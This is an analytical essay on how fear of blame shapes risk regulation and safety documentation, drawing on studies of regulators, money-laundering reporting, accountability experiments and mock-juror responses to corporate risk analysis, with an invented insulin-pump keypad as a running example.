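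Demeritt and colleagues think part of the reason is how each system allocates responsibility. HSE makes workplace safety policy and enforces much of it, so it has nobody else to blame after an accident. After 23 Chinese cockle-pickers drowned in Morecambe Bay in 2004, HSE revised its guidance and stepped up enforcement, but a spokesman said it could not be sure of preventing another such tragedy, adding, "You can't eliminate risk, life is full of risk". In food, the FSA sets policy but local councils do most of the inspecting, so the FSA can keep promising safe food and blame the business or the council if someone falls ill.

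The researchers draw a narrower claim from this than the original theory makes. They expect a body that both makes the rules and carries them out to want the language of risk more, because it needs a way to explain its failures. Where several bodies divide the work, each can shift blame to another and has less need to admit that some harm is acceptable.

The local food inspectors fit this claim quite well. They are the ones who have to explain a missed visit, and in the late 1980s they began to schedule visits by risk, years before central government made it compulsory, using a system they knew from workplace safety. But Demeritt and colleagues also report that the inspectors were short of money and thought scheduling by risk was sensible. Either reason might explain the change on its own.

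Meat inspection is a harder case for the claim. The FSA does this work itself, yet inspectors still check every carcass against a list of animal diseases, many of them now rare. The FSA would like to make the system risk-based, as the claim predicts, but EU rules and the influence of vets have kept the current one in place.

The timing also counts against blame as the explanation. Parliament gave workplace safety its risk-based goal in 1974, in the same Act that created HSE, so HSE cannot have invented the goal to protect itself. Demeritt and colleagues trace the goal to Lord Robens, the head of the National Coal Board, whose official review led to the Act. Blame better explains what HSE did afterwards. In 1988 it published a framework on tolerable risk to explain its trade-offs to a public inquiry into a nuclear power station.

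Pressure can also push regulators away from the language of risk. When horse meat was found in products sold as beef, a minister who usually favoured deregulation pressed the FSA to make producers and shops test all processed beef, regardless of the danger to health. The language of risk may also protect people less than they hope. Demeritt and colleagues cite some evidence that courts are more likely to convict an employer when someone has actually been hurt, although the legal test is only whether the precautions were reasonable beforehand.

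Dividing responsibility can shift blame, and it can also lead people to overlook the danger itself. In an earlier study of three British regimes, including the BSE controls, Rothstein (2002), in *Neglected risk regulation*, found that inspectors in complicated systems may stop noticing a danger or stop thinking that the rules about it matter. In such a system, risk assessments may be missing simply because everyone has lost sight of the hazard.

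### France and Germany

Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2013), in *Risk and the limits of governance*, found that the language of risk had colonized government in the UK but spread much less in France and Germany. They attribute the difference to each country's established ideas about what the state owes its citizens and how it should answer for failure. Scrutiny alone does not seem to explain the difference, because it should have spread the language of risk across much of Europe.

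Because French citizens expect the state to provide security and the constitution guarantees them equality, officials find it hard to say openly that some people will have to bear a risk for the common good. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the health minister decided to vaccinate the whole population, although vaccinating a third would have produced herd immunity. According to Rothstein, she had no legal grounds for choosing which third to vaccinate.

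In Germany the obstacle is a constitutional duty to protect people from "dangers". The state must act if a danger exists and has no right to interfere if one doesn't. Courts tolerate very small "residual" risks but have no method for weighing larger ones against the cost of reducing them. When opponents of nuclear power went to court in the 1970s and 1980s, judges disagreed about what risk was acceptable and gave inconsistent rulings.

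*The limits and variety of risk-based governance* (Krieger, 2013) compared flood management in Germany and England and found that national institutions shaped even the definition of risk. The German state undertakes to protect everyone from any flood likely to occur at least once in a hundred years, so it gives thinly populated countryside the same protection as a city. An English official who weighed the damage as well as the likelihood would protect the city first.

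French officials face blame too. Rothstein mentions a French clinician whom a court convicted of manslaughter after her patient killed an elderly man. So a country can punish failure severely without adopting the British habit of calling it a risk. Rothstein suggests that French officials make their trade-offs in private and rely on crisis units to catch trouble early, while German officials leave difficult questions to experts and to negotiation between organized interests. These differences fit the theory if scrutiny produces the language of risk only where national law and custom support it. That condition makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes it easier to defend against cases that don't seem to fit.

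These differences in language may not affect safety much. *Varieties of Risk Regulation in Europe* compares workplace safety in Germany, France, the UK and the Netherlands. Britain openly balances risk against cost and the others set more ambitious goals, but the study found no systematic difference in how strictly they protect workers. All four countries make trade-offs, but they differ in how openly they make them and how they justify them. This is good evidence against the suspicion that regulators who talk about acceptable risk must be protecting people less. British regulators who acknowledge a trade-off in a document may simply be more candid than regulators who promise complete safety.

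Much of this research belongs to a project called HowSAFE, short for How States Account for Failure in Europe. It covered six policy areas, from flooding to education, according to HowSAFE's *How states account for failure in Europe, Interview data*. The UK team alone held 56 interviews, mostly with senior regulators and others involved in regulation, but it could release only three transcripts because the rest would have identified the speakers. The secrecy is understandable and may have made officials more honest about blame, but outsiders cannot check the evidence they would most want to check, which is the evidence about motives.

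### Tests since 2020

More recent work complicates the contrast between countries. Paul and Huber's *Risk-based Regulation in Continental Europe* (2015) had already described a turn to risk in German workplace safety. In a study of German food safety, flood protection and workplace safety, Paul found that regional and local bodies had adopted risk-based regulation themselves, partly by adapting to what others were doing and partly because it suited their own strategies. The constitution evidently did not prevent this. Imitation is also a simpler explanation than blame, because an office may copy its neighbours' scoring system without feeling threatened.

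Borraz, Beaussier and colleagues (2022), in *Why regulators assess risk differently*, had a better test, because EU law required every member state to base its food inspections on risk. They used 50 interviews, a survey and policy documents to compare how regulators in England, Germany, France and the Netherlands met this requirement. The regulators scored businesses in importantly different ways, and so disagreed about which kinds most needed a visit. Borraz and colleagues attribute this to each country's long-standing style of regulation and the way its food businesses are organized. Officials had largely built their old inspection practices into the new scores, much as Defra and the universities had done with risk management.

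This weakens the idea that risk language transforms whatever it reaches. It also means that we can't learn much about what countries' regulators do by counting the countries that use the language.

Workplace safety rules also have an alternative explanation. *The boundary conditions for regulation* (Rothstein, Paul and Demeritt, 2020) examines how these rules developed alongside the schemes that compensate injured workers. If the welfare system already pays for an injury, the regulator's job may differ for reasons unrelated to its reputation. *Risk Management in the Public Sector* (Gourbier, Iacuzzi and colleagues, 2024) compares the rules that central governments in France, Germany and Italy set for managing their own risks. The rules differed widely, although all three countries mainly treated risk as a threat. The study did not measure how much blame officials faced, so its result is consistent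 with the theory but does not test it.

In *Analyse and rule*, Paul (2020) notes that researchers have separately explained the rise of risk analysis as a way for officials to solve problems, defend their institutions or gain power. A regulator that starts scoring its inspections might have any or all of these motives. To tell them apart, researchers would need to study a regulator whose exposure to blame changed while its budget, powers and legal duties stayed the same. Britain's water privatization comes closest, but it changed the owners, prices and disclosure rules at once.

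## How the wish to avoid blame alters a safety argument

Research on risk colonization is mostly about how whole institutions come to talk about risk. Someone who fears blame can also change a single document, and political scientists have described most of the ways to do this, though they were writing about politicians.

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others and switch to whichever position is popular. They even give up discretion that could have earned them credit. An engineer who signs a safety case can expect even less credit, because nobody sees the accidents the engineer prevented.

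Hood (2011) sorts blame avoidance strategies into three types. Presentational strategies shape how people see an event, for instance by winning the argument, changing the subject or keeping a low profile. Agency strategies settle who is responsible, often by delegating. Policy strategies use ways of working that attract little blame, such as following a fixed rule or doing what everyone else does.

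In a safety case, presentation covers the wording and arrangement of the material. Agency covers who writes and signs each part, and who has to make its assumptions come true. Policy covers what the organization chooses to assess and by what method. Hood doesn't think blame avoidance is always bad, because it can help to make clear who is responsible. An engineer who insists on a named owner for every hazard, to avoid blame for a colleague's hazard, has improved the safety case.

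### What changes in the document

The examples below are invented. They all concern the insulin pump whose keypad sometimes registers a digit twice, and they assume that the engineers know about the fault. Inquiries and court files contain real ones.

A writer can narrow the scope of a safety case until it excludes the worst accident, for example by writing "This safety case covers single doses of up to 10 units." A patient who enters 5 and gets 55 is outside that scope, so every claim in the safety case can be true although nobody has examined the worst accident. Every safety case needs a scope, and Hawkins limits the example argument to the pump as it ships to wholesalers. The 10-unit limit protects patients if the software refuses any larger dose, but if the software accepts 55 units, it protects only the company.

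A writer can also deal with a danger by assuming that the user will prevent it, as in "The user checks the dose on the display before confirming it." The fault is still there, but any accident will now look like the patient's mistake, so the writer has chosen a scapegoat in advance. Stating assumptions is good practice, and Hawkins's method requires it. The engineers could test this one by watching tired patients use the pump at night and counting how many check the display, but a defensive writer would prefer not to find out.

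The wish to avoid blame can also lead a writer to offer proof of procedure as proof of safety, as in "Qualified staff tested the keypad under Procedure 14, and the review board approved the results." This may be true, but it doesn't describe how the keypad performed. Hawkins separates risk arguments from confidence arguments. Everything in a risk argument must have a direct role in the causal chain leading to the hazard, while a confidence argument gives reasons to trust the risk argument, such as the competence of the staff. The keypad statement is a confidence argument with no risk argument to support. It also resembles the surrender of discretion that Weaver describes, because an engineer who keeps strictly to Procedure 14 is hard to blame for problems the procedure misses but gives up the chance to catch them.

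People sometimes leave doubts out of the written record. The minutes of a design meeting might read, "Keypad discussed. No further action," even though an engineer had pointed out that the testers all had dry hands and that patients often don't. Nobody has lied, but the next team will have to rediscover the problem, and an investigator won't be able to tell whether the team resolved the doubt or ignored it. This is probably the hardest change to detect, because the document contains no statement that a reviewer could challenge.

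When several organizations share the writing, there may be nobody who takes responsibility for the conclusion. The keypad supplier writes, "Repeated signals are harmless provided that the software rejects them." The software supplier writes, "The software is safe provided that the keypad sends one signal per press." Both statements are defensible, but the pump is dangerous because each supplier has left repeated signals for the other to prevent or reject. The pump's manufacturer then binds the two documents together and signs only for having compiled them. Some division of labour is unavoidable, but somebody has to sign for the claim that the whole pump is adequately safe.

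Finally, a writer can add disclaimers and trivial hazards until the serious ones are hard to find. Hazard 212 is "User drops carrying case on foot." The keypad fault is hazard 548, and both are rated "medium." Every entry is true, and the company can later prove that it disclosed the fault. Hawkins warns against putting material into a safety case "just in case" and links the habit to the Nimrod safety case's lack of focus on risk.

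### When silence pays

Whether a writer leaves a hazard out or buries it depends on the penalties. In an invented example, a hazard has a 1% chance of causing an accident. Recording it halves that chance, because someone may then fix the problem, but takes the writer 0.2 units of effort. After an accident, the writer receives 100 units of blame if the hazard was on record and 30 if it wasn't, and society suffers 1,000 units of harm. The units are arbitrary.

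| | Record the hazard | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 0.5% | 1% |
| Author's effort | 0.2 | 0 |
| Author's expected blame | 0.5% × 100 = 0.5 | 1% × 30 = 0.3 |
| Author's total expected cost | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Society's expected loss | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 1% × 1,000 = 10 |

Recording the hazard saves society 5 but leaves the author 0.4 worse off, so a self-interested author omits it. Recording it becomes the better choice for the author when the blame for an unrecorded hazard exceeds 70, because 1% of 70 is 0.7.

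The blame for silence is an average, since investigators may never learn that the author knew. Suppose that authors receive blame of 150 if investigators find out and none if they don't. An average of 30 then means that investigators find out one time in five. To raise the average to 70, they would have to find out nearly half the time. Better investigation can therefore raise the average just as harsher punishment can.

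Society could instead blame people less when they record hazards. If the blame for silence stayed at 30, the blame for a recorded hazard would have to fall below 20 for the author to record it. Equal blame isn't enough, because recording the hazard would save the author only 0.15 in expected blame and take 0.2 in effort. Making the record more useful would also help. If recording the hazard cut the chance of an accident to less than 0.1%, the author would record it even at the original penalties.

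The result depends on the assumption that people blame an organization much more for a hazard it recorded than for one it didn't. In the ruling on the knitting factories, two firms became liable earlier because they understood the danger, which gives some reason to believe the assumption. Experiments on how jurors react to written risk analysis test it more directly.

### Crying wolf

The penalty for silence can be set too high. If it were 10,000 in the same example, the author would be better off recording any hazard with more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing an accident.

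Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled this problem for banks, which must report transactions they suspect of being money laundering. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is criminal, and can then pay to file a report. The government sees whether the bank reported the transaction but not how suspicious it looked, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

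If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't bother to monitor. A moderate fine makes it monitor and report only what looks suspicious, which is the best outcome. A very high fine makes it report everything. The bank reports even an innocent-looking transaction when

(chance that it is laundering) × (chance that investigators prove it) × (fine) > (cost of a report).

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction that looks suspicious then has a 1 in 12 chance of being laundering, and one that looks innocent has a chance of about 1 in 900. Suppose also that monitoring costs $1, a report costs $50, and investigators prove 1% of the laundering that the bank fails to report. A fine of about $71,000 then makes monitoring worthwhile. Above about $4.5 million, the bank saves money by reporting every transaction.

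Once that happens, the government learns nothing from a report, and it prosecutes no more laundering than it would with no reports. Society is worse off than if there were no fines, because the bank has paid for useless monitoring and paperwork. The model even implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate it harder, which already raises the bank's chance of a fine. Takáts suggests lower fines, or charging banks a fee for each report because each report makes the others less informative.

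Takáts draws a parallel with product warnings, where companies that fear lawsuits may list so many dangers that customers stop reading. The model fits a hazard log less closely because the bank in it can only report or stay silent, while an engineer can also rate how serious a hazard is. A long log therefore does the most damage when the ratings don't separate the serious hazards from the rest.

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries with the same rating, 10 of which are serious. A reviewer with time to check 100 at random will find one serious hazard on average, and about a third of the time will find none. If the writer had left out 900 of the trivial entries, the reviewer would have found all 10.

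### What happened to the bank reports

Takáts's American figures fit the model. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, imposed fines of $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004 for failures to report. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999, and FinCEN complained of "defensive filing". But prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts had no comparison group of banks whose fines stayed the same.

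The effect isn't inevitable. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) reports that when countries told banks to use their own judgement about risk instead of fixed rules, banks in most of those countries filed more reports, and the reports became less informative. But banks in the Netherlands filed fewer and better reports. Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to legal institutions and legal culture.

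A stronger test comes from Italy, where Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, followed 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them, and the study compared each of these banks before and after its inspection with similar banks that had no inspection. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports afterward. The increase came mainly from banks that supervisors had also disciplined, with measures ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Low-risk and high-risk reports, as rated by the authority that received them, rose by similar amounts, and the high-risk share didn't change significantly. If these banks had been raising false alarms, most of the extra reports should have been of little use.

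After an inspection, the share of reports that the banks rated high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, with no matching rise in the authority's ratings. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either had become more worried about what they found or wanted to look more worried.

Supervisors didn't choose which banks to inspect at random, and the researchers worked for the two bodies that carried out the inspections, the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit. Still, this is better evidence than a national trend, and it shows that pressure can increase the number of reports without lowering their average quality.

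dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reached a less favourable conclusion from Italian data for 2009 to 2012, the years after Italy adopted the risk-based approach. They found that false alarms had probably increased, and inferred from their model that banks were missing fewer criminals. The two studies can both be right, because an inspection may improve one bank's reporting in a system that already produces too many reports. The later study also suggests that over-reporting has a benefit, since a bank that reports more innocent customers may let fewer guilty ones through.

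American institutions now file far more reports than when Takáts wrote. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened in fiscal year 2025, 11.7% began with a report from a bank or other business, including routine reports of large cash transactions. But in 88.6% of the investigations, at least one such report mentioned the main suspect.

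Investigators thus use the reports mostly to look up people they already suspect, a use that Takáts's model leaves out. A report can be useful as a record even if it is useless as a warning. A padded hazard log has the same limited value. After a keypad has hurt a patient, an investigator can easily find the entry about it, but by then it is too late to prevent the injury.

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk activity. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, supervisors would generally take major action only over "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN also accepts in the proposal that no bank can catch every illicit transaction. The proposal comes close to Takáts's advice because a bank would have less to fear from a single omission.

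### Probative blindness

Safety work can also be uninformative when nobody is hiding or burying anything. The safety researchers Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that raises people's confidence although it could not have revealed the danger. Suppose the keypad has a fault that makes it register a digit twice, but only when it is damp. The engineers test it dry, pressing every key 10,000 times with a mechanical finger. The keypad would pass with or without the fault, so passing is no evidence that the fault is absent. The team may still become more confident, and the 10,000 presses per key make the safety case look stronger.

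The problem is the same as with a bank that reports everything. A report or test result is informative only if different facts would probably have changed it. It is therefore useful to ask, about any piece of safety work, what result would have made the team change the design or stop the project. If nobody can name one, the work may have been for show.

Probative blindness can occur without a defensive motive, and the engineers may sincerely think that the dry test was good. But a person who wants to avoid blame has a reason to prefer such tests, because they produce favourable evidence and never lead to an awkward memorandum.

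Hawkins tries to prevent this by having the writer stop after building each level of the argument, look for reasons why it might be wrong, and deal with them before going further. An independent reviewer examines the result. Wilkinson (2014) relies more on the regulator. The engineer Nancy Leveson had criticized safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, and Wilkinson, in a review of her paper *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, replied that this was why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by a regulator.

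Wilkinson had worked for the British offshore regulator and helped to design the Australian one, so he is partly defending his own work. He quotes a 2003 review for HSE, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. But he agrees with Leveson that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of the safety case from that of other changes.

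A regulator who asks to see the damp test can expose the gap before anyone is hurt. In the worked example's terms, such questions make staying silent less attractive. They work less well when nobody wrote the doubt down, because the regulator has to think of it independently.

### Telling defensiveness from other causes

If the keypad is missing from the hazard log, the reason may be fear of blame, but it may also be ignorance, lack of money, a trade secret or a sincere belief that the keypad was fine. Only evidence from outside the log can show which reason applies.

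Test notes, repair records and customer complaints can show whether the company knew about a fault. If a technician described the fault a month before the engineers finished the log, the company can't claim it didn't know. The engineers still might, since the technician's note may never have reached them.

If entries are missing because the team lacked time or money, they should be the ones that take the most work, including some that would embarrass nobody, and they should appear once the team has more time. Gaps left to avoid blame should cluster around faults that the company could have prevented, and a bigger budget should do little to fill them.

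It is easier to check whether secrecy explains an omission if the document has several versions. A company guarding a design from competitors, or a weakness from attackers, can still describe it in the regulator's confidential copy. A company that fears a lawsuit will want to keep the information out of any version a court could obtain, and may discuss it only by telephone or with its lawyers.

Overconfidence is the hardest to rule out, because an overconfident engineer writes the same things as a defensive one but believes them. Their actions may differ, since people who think a keypad is safe have little reason to tell repair staff to replace it quietly or to set money aside for claims. Even this evidence can mislead, because the company might replace a keypad only because a cheaper one had become available.

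The most direct test for blame avoidance is to change what the author stands to lose and keep everything else the same. Researchers could ask engineers to list a product's hazards anonymously and compare the answers with the log they signed. They could also compare drafts from before and after the lawyers read them. Hazards that appear only in the anonymous list or the early draft would suggest fear of blame, because the engineers' knowledge and budget are the same in both versions. But a lawyer may delete a sentence because it is wrong, and people may be less careful when they don't have to sign. An overworked engineer may also leave out an embarrassing fault both to save time and to avoid blame.

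Better records would make these comparisons easier. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt, or "defeater", that is raised about a safety argument. The form records who raised the doubt, what prompted it, why the team accepted or dismissed it and what risk remains. It also keeps the exchange of challenge and reply, because an auditor can learn as much from a rejected objection as from an accepted one. With a card for the keypad, an investigator could see at once that the team knew about the fault and why it did nothing.

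Gohar and colleagues based the form on 46 publications and tried it on two systems, but they haven't yet studied how engineers use it at work. An injured patient's lawyer would look for a signed card that dismisses a doubt. Unless courts give companies credit for keeping such cards, engineers with more to hide will have more reason to leave them blank.

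## Experiments on accountability and blame

Whether engineers record a fault depends partly on how expecting to be questioned affects their thinking, and partly on how harshly other people punish a company for a danger it had written down. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested both effects in controlled experiments.

### Thinking before and after taking a stand

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Participants also listed their thoughts about each policy, and the researchers promised to keep these lists confidential. Some participants expected no discussion, while the others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Of those expecting a conversation,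 some believed the other person was liberal, some believed the person was conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views. The researchers randomly assigned participants to list their thoughts either before or after giving their opinions.

Coders scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who says only that the death penalty is barbaric scores 1, while someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person scores 3.

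| Whom the participant expected to face | Average score, thoughts first | Average score, opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex way when they had not yet given an opinion and expected questions from someone whose views they didn't know, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections. When people had already given their opinions, expecting to justify them had the opposite effect, and they mostly looked for reasons they were right. Giving an opinion did not by itself make people's thinking less complex, since those who expected no discussion scored about the same whether or not they had already given one.

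All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they gave an opinion, so early warning alone was not enough to make them more self-critical. They also had to think before they committed themselves. If engineers behave similarly, a team should be more self-critical in a hazard log it writes while it can still change the insulin pump's keypad than in a safety case it writes once the factory is making pumps. This should hold even if the team has always known that a regulator would read both.

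People who knew their audience's views shifted their own stated views towards them. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, those who listed their thoughts first averaged 5.49 if they expected a liberal audience, 4.37 if they expected a conservative one and 4.80 if they expected none. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that some people who move towards an audience "snap back" when it disappears. An engineer who knows which conclusion the regulator favours may therefore give it without believing it.

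The differences in complexity were statistically reliable but modest, and even the highest-scoring group averaged well below 3. The scores measure how many sides of a question people saw, not whether they were right. As evidence on accuracy, Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which accountability reduced overconfidence and made people more willing to revise a first impression. Those experiments used different tasks, so they support the general idea but don't replicate this experiment. Tetlock and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

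Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large literature to find when accountability weakens people's biases, strengthens them or makes no difference. They found that it encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions, chiefly when people don't know their audience's views and haven't already committed to a position. A later review by Hall (2015) also reports both helpful and harmful effects, including flawed performance evaluations among the harmful ones. Accountability can therefore make people defensive or careful, depending on the person and the conditions.

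### Answering for the method or the result

The type of accountability also matters. Under process accountability, others judge how a person reached a decision, and under outcome accountability they judge how it turned out. An engineer who answers for process has to show that the keypad tests were sensible given what the team knew, while one who answers for outcomes has to explain why a patient got the wrong dose, however good the tests were.

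Process accountability looks fairer because it doesn't punish bad luck, but it has a drawback when conditions change. In tasks of this kind, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) found in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* that people who answered for process tended to stick too closely to the rules, while people who answered for outcomes tended to stray too far from them. An engineer who faithfully follows a test procedure that never involves a damp keypad is sticking too closely to the rules.

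### Mock jurors and written risk analysis

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested how jurors treat a company that has weighed safety against cost in writing. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury had ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish a defendant. Viscusi thought the company's analysis of fire risks had helped provoke the award.

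Each of 489 adults eligible for jury service read one version of a car accident case. In the main versions, the company had chosen not to redesign the electrical system, which would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. The versions differed in whether the company had done an analysis and, if so, what value it had put on a life. In one version it used the $800,000 from the court award, and in another the $3 million that the US road safety regulator used at the time.

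Viscusi (2002) tested two more versions on another 206 people. In one, a staff engineer had done an analysis that the company never used. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and other improvements, and that it had chosen design changes that might save more lives for less money. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports the results together.

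| What the company had done | Jurors favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 a life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million a life | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with its benefits explained | 76% | $1 million |

A company that expected such jurors would have a reason not to do the analysis. If it did one anyway, it would have a reason to assign a low value to life, since the more protective figure nearly tripled the award. The ratios of 3.5 to 1 and 10 to 1 are also relevant to the earlier worked example, in which a recorded hazard drew about three times as much blame as an unrecorded one.

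Viscusi's comparison differs somewhat from the choice an engineer faces. In the version with no analysis, the company thought there might be some risk but did not believe it was significant. Viscusi did not test a company that knew of the danger, kept it out of its records and was then found out, and jurors might well have punished that company most. Nor did he test one that did the analysis and then paid for the redesign. The awards might encourage companies to stop analysing risks, but they might also encourage them to fix what the analysis finds.

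### Why the jurors punished analysis

Viscusi explains the $10 million award by anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number already in view. Jurors who wanted the company to take safety more seriously than it had may have felt they needed to go well above its own $3 million figure. Anchoring explains the difference between the two valuations better than it explains the hostility to analysis in general.

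In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the results but disputes Viscusi's claim that they show hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. All the participants knew about the accident, so hindsight cannot easily explain why the results differed between versions. MacCoun suggests that a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice may be part of the explanation. Experiments in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) make this plausible, because people reacted with moral outrage to trade-offs that put a price on something they held sacred. If jurors feel this way about human life, a memorandum that puts a price on it will offend them even if the calculations are sound.

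The company may also have used too low a value for a life. At $3 million a life, preventing ten deaths is worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the redesign. But in the 2015 article Viscusi criticizes General Motors for valuing lives too low and says that research from around the time of the 1999 trial supported about $7 million. At that value, the $40 million redesign was worth $70 million and the company should have made it. Jurors who thought the company had undervalued lives therefore had good reason, although this doesn't explain why they were more lenient towards a company that had done no calculation.

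The explained version is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants companies to write things down, but it is hard to interpret. Jurors read that the company's analyses had led to real safety improvements, so they may have been rewarding the company for those improvements rather than for its explanation. Viscusi's accounts also differ on whether analysis made punitive awards more frequent. The abstract of the 2000 working paper says it did, while the 2015 article says it raised only the size of the awards.

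The experiment later became part of a book, *Punitive Damages*, whose research Exxon had largely paid for. *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) criticizes the book for drawing broad conclusions about juries from short, one-sided case descriptions. In one of the book's other experiments, only two of the thirteen sentences describing the case gave the defendant's side. Vidmar also notes that punitive awards are uncommon. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year from 1989 to 1998, of which just over 7%, or fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases. A company that avoids risk analysis for fear of punitive damages is therefore guarding against a rare event, though its lawyers may care more about a single verdict in the billions than about how rare such awards are.

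Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, calls the finding about cost-benefit analysis striking but thinks the book presents its results in a slanted way. The book judges jurors by whether their awards would deter companies efficiently and ignores retribution, another purpose of punitive damages. By the standard of retribution, a juror who punishes a company more for knowingly accepting ten deaths is not making a mistake.

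The incentive may be weaker outside the United States. In England, judges rather than juries decide nearly all civil claims. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found a sample of American state judges less prone to errors about risk than ordinary citizens. MacCoun replies that at least two studies have found hindsight bias in judges too.

Viscusi's remedy is to bar plaintiffs from introducing a company's analysis as evidence if it follows federal methods and shows that a safety measure was not worth its cost. A company that rejected a measure its own analysis supported would not be protected. The rule would remove some of the penalty for putting an analysis in writing, but it would also keep the best evidence of what the company knew from the jury.

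### Moving the blame to someone else

A company can also keep its analysis and give the decision to somebody else. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether delegating a decision also shifts the blame for it. One participant could split money equally among four people, split it in favour of themselves and a second participant, or let the second participant choose between these splits. The other two could then pay to punish. When the first participant delegated and the second chose the unfair split, most of the punishment fell on the second. Participants also delegated more often when they could be punished, so avoiding blame was evidently one of their motives.

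Since the delegate also profited from the unfair split, the first participant could guess that the delegate would choose it and still escape most of the punishment. This fits the earlier suggestion that Britain's Food Standards Agency can promise safe food partly because local councils do most of the inspecting. But in the experiment it was unusually clear who decided, whereas an investigator may have no obvious person to punish when two suppliers each leave a keypad fault for the other to deal with.

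People can also shift blame when the party they want to blame cannot legally bear it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 199 Americans two cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accident or a loss, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. Acting as jurors, they divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the system and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

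About 36% of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was excluded, one participant added its 15% to the company's share. The second increased the other three shares proportionally, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

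How much blame moved depends on which of these answers is right. If the company should take on all of its system's fault, some of the fault went to the victim or the user instead in 73% of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people shifted blame towards the victim or user, because scaling up the shares requires no change of mind about anyone. But Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so some of the shift may come from people reconsidering their first answer. The third juror seems to have reconsidered, since removing the AI is no reason to find the company less at fault. The researchers had also written two of the four cases so that the company did not cause the harm.

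In the last stage of the experiment, jurors divided the fault again after learning how their percentages would affect the money, sometimes under rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Few responses crossed a threshold (10 of 258 under such rules and 3 of 131 in the comparison group). None of the jurors who crossed one and gave a written reason mentioned the money. One cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. These cases are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how a sensible written justification can leave out what probably prompted the decision.

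### From the laboratory to the hazard log

Participants in these experiments thought about a question or judged someone else's conduct, and none had to decide what to put in a safety document. Tetlock and colleagues came closest to studying the writer's position, but their participants listed thoughts that the audience would never see. They therefore measured what accountability made people think of, which may differ from what it makes them disclose. For example, the possibility of a regulator's questions might make an engineer think of the damp keypad but also leave it out of the log.

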